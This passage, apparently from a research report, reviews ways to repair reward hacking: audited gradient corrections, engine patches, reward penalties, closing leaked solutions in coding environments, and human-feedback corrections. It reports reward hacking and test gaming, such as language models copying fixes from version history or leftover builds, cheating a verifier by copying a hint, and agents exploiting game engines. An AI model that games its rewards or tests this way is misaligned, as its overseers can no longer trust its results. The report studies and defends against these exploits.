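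As explained at the start of this report, the training record can't show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues extend this result to repairs. If a method uses only the verifier's feedback and reduces one group of accepted answers in favour of another, the first group could be wrong and the second right, or the reverse. Training looks identical in both cases, so a method that helps in one does harm in the other. No such method can guarantee fewer errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

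This also applies to penalties for moving away from a reference policy. It doesn't contradict the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved, because they assume the correlation with the true reward is known, and the verifier can't supply that information.

An audit supplies the missing information directly by revealing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction in which accepted errors become more likely, and push the other way. The corrected update is

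$$g_R - \lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

where $g_R$ is the usual direction that increases reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that lies along $g_R$, so that at each moment acceptance keeps growing as fast as it would have. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so any resulting reduction in errors has to appear as an increase in correct answers. If the designers audit only a quarter of accepted answers, each error they find counts four times, which makes the estimate right on average but noisier.

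They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task designed to encourage cheating. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, producing twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one error in the other ten, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. The table shows percentages of all answers on test prompts, averaged over five runs. "Plain" corrections leave out the projection.

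| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Plain correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection made little difference in the end, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness after five of the twenty rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

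The conditions were favourable because a program did the audits without mistakes and 56% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, so almost any sample would have included many errors. If only 1% of accepted answers had been wrong, 72 random audits would have had a 48% chance of missing them all. In games, an auditor who checks whether the level was finished may also not notice how the player finished it. The theory also assumes that verifiers never reject correct answers, which is false for wrappers that can't parse a good chess move.

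### Patching the engine

An engine patch removes an exploit for every agent and every reward function. After the StarCraft researchers changed the boundary that handed control to the built-in player, no agent could use that boundary to win battles. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, a patch changes what each policy leads to, so the two policies that made the reward hackable may no longer do so.

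Designers have to understand a fault before they can patch it, and the patch leaves other faults in place. A patch can also prevent legitimate play, as a ban on retreating would have done in StarCraft.

Designers can check a patch by replaying stored trajectories in the patched engine to confirm that the exploit no longer earns the reward and that some legitimate wins still do. This works best when the patch affects only the faulty moment. If it changes the physics throughout the game, the same actions will lead to different states, and a legitimate win may fail even if the reward is now correct.

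### Changing the reward

Changing the reward is often easier than changing the engine, but a penalty has to be larger than the gain from the exploit. In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns 6 points more than the detour. If stepping on the tile on the shortcut carried a 5-point penalty, the shortcut would still be better by 1 point, so the best policy would not change. A 10-point penalty would make the detour better by 4 points.

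The repaired reward would still be hackable. With the 10-point penalty, an agent that takes the detour only under supervision averages 39 points of observed reward and a hidden score of 29. An agent that always takes it when unsupervised, but only 80% of the time under supervision, averages 38.6 on both. The reward therefore still ranks the first agent higher, even though its hidden score is lower. But the policy that earns the most reward is now to take the detour every time, as the designers want. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful repairs. A designer can often make the best policy earn the most reward without ranking all the others correctly, though an agent that stops learning too early may still end up with one of the wrongly ranked policies.

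Potential-based shaping can't do this job, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Removing leaked solutions and protecting the tests

Agents that write code can sometimes find the answer to a task in their environment. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of work at once, including fixing software, adding features and doing office tasks. In CodeWorld, the environment for adding features, a model earned 1 point if its code passed every required test and 0 otherwise.

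The models found copies of the code they were supposed to write. Some were in leftover build folders, installed packages or parallel source directories. In bug-fixing tasks, one model looked up the real fix in the project's version history. In one early run, this kind of copying occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The tests worked as intended, since the copied code had the required features.

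Zhang and colleagues deleted the revealing history, leftover builds, installed copies and parallel directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so that a model couldn't pass by editing the tests.

The two measures stop different kinds of cheating. Deleting copies of the code forces the model to write it, but only if the designers have found every copy, and a model with internet access might find another. Protecting the tests ensures that the designers' checks decide the reward, but it doesn't make those checks more thorough. Neither measure would have stopped box surfing or the hallucinated Oracle, where the agents used only ordinary moves and never touched the scoring code.

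The paper gives no rate of copying after the repairs, so it shows which leaks the researchers closed but not how much hacking remained. Closing leaks also removes some of the successes available for training, which were already scarce. In the same environment, about 83% of tasks produced no success in eight initial attempts. Finding easier tasks is a better way to address this scarcity than leaving the leaks in place.

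Telling models not to hack takes less work than any of these repairs, but in the tests with planted loopholes it reduced hacking without eliminating it.

### Adding human review

People can supply what the reward left out, as in the human-engine verification that Zhou and colleagues proposed for game scenes, but human time is expensive. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) try to use less of it by keeping the designers' reward and asking people only for corrections.

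Their method repeats a cycle. An agent trains on the current reward. A reviewer then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy and says which are better. A neural network learns a correction $g$ from these judgments, and the next agent trains on

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. The correction has to explain the reviewer's preferences, but the training procedure discourages it from changing rewards where the original already agreed with the reviewer. Where they disagreed, it prefers to lower the reward for the worse trajectory over raising it for the better one, because most proxies fail by being too generous to something.

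In Boat Race, for example, laps and oscillation both earn 25 points in 50 steps, but a reviewer would prefer the laps. Oscillation includes 25 counterclockwise steps, while laps include none. A correction of −1 for each counterclockwise step, with no other change to the rewards, would reduce the return from oscillation to zero and leave the return from laps at 25.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on simulated tasks known for reward hacking, their method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preference judgments than learning a reward from scratch. The judgments came from a formula that favours the trajectory with the higher true return, so the experiments don't test whether people would notice reward hacking. The raters who watched a robot hand through a single camera would have approved of its fake grasps, and a correction learned from their preferences would have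 preserved the exploit.

### Whether repeated patching converges

Suppose an environment starts with $n$ faults worth exploiting, and each patch removes one but introduces $m$ new ones on average. The expected number of patches needed to remove them all is

$$n + nm + nm^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-m}$$

provided that $m$ is less than 1. Ten faults would take about 13 patches if one patch in five introduces a new fault, and 50 if four in five do. If each patch introduces one or more on average, the process has no finite expected end. Real faults are not so uniform, but the calculation explains why small, well-understood patches are preferable to large ones.

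Correcting NetHack's Oracle task stopped the hallucination exploit, and the agent could still solve the task honestly. In hide-and-seek, researchers added walls to stop the hiders from running away, but the hiders later learned a new exploit, pushing ramps out through the walls.

Zhang and colleagues describe repeated repairs in more detail. In their office tasks, a language model helped grade each attempt and was too lenient about malformed commands. One attempt earned full reward even though the software had rejected its commands 90 times. Such commands spread until nearly every turn contained one and the reward collapsed. The researchers classify this as a grading weakness rather than reward hacking, but the repairs followed the same cycle.

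| Repair | Restarted from step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points off for each malformed command | 70 | Performance degraded again at step 146 |
| Maximum length halved and turns cut from 150 to 50 | 130 | Reward collapsed again at step 187 |
| First malformed command ends the attempt with zero reward | 170 | Training remained stable to step 270 |

The last repair held for 100 steps, while the earlier ones had lasted 76 and 57. It left nothing to gain from the unwanted behaviour, whereas the earlier repairs had only reduced the gain. But it did not protect against every change in training. A later stage still ended an attempt at the first malformed command, yet when the researchers trained on one kind of task at a time, commands began to fail again and the reward fell to zero at step 25. Training remained stable when they mixed all the tasks in every update.

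One theoretical result supports convergence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for a version of their method, the average shortfall per round from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof applies to small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory. If a designer of Boat Race knows that direction of travel matters but not how much, enough comparisons will determine the weight, but the theorem doesn't apply if direction isn't among the features.

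In most real games, nobody has such a list, so designers have to decide when to stop looking for faults. If 100 independent training runs produce no exploit that reviewers can recognize, the chance of one in the next run is probably below about 3%. That estimate holds only for the same agent, engine and training method. A more capable agent may find new faults, so designers need to repeat the audits whenever they change the agent, even if they haven't changed the game.
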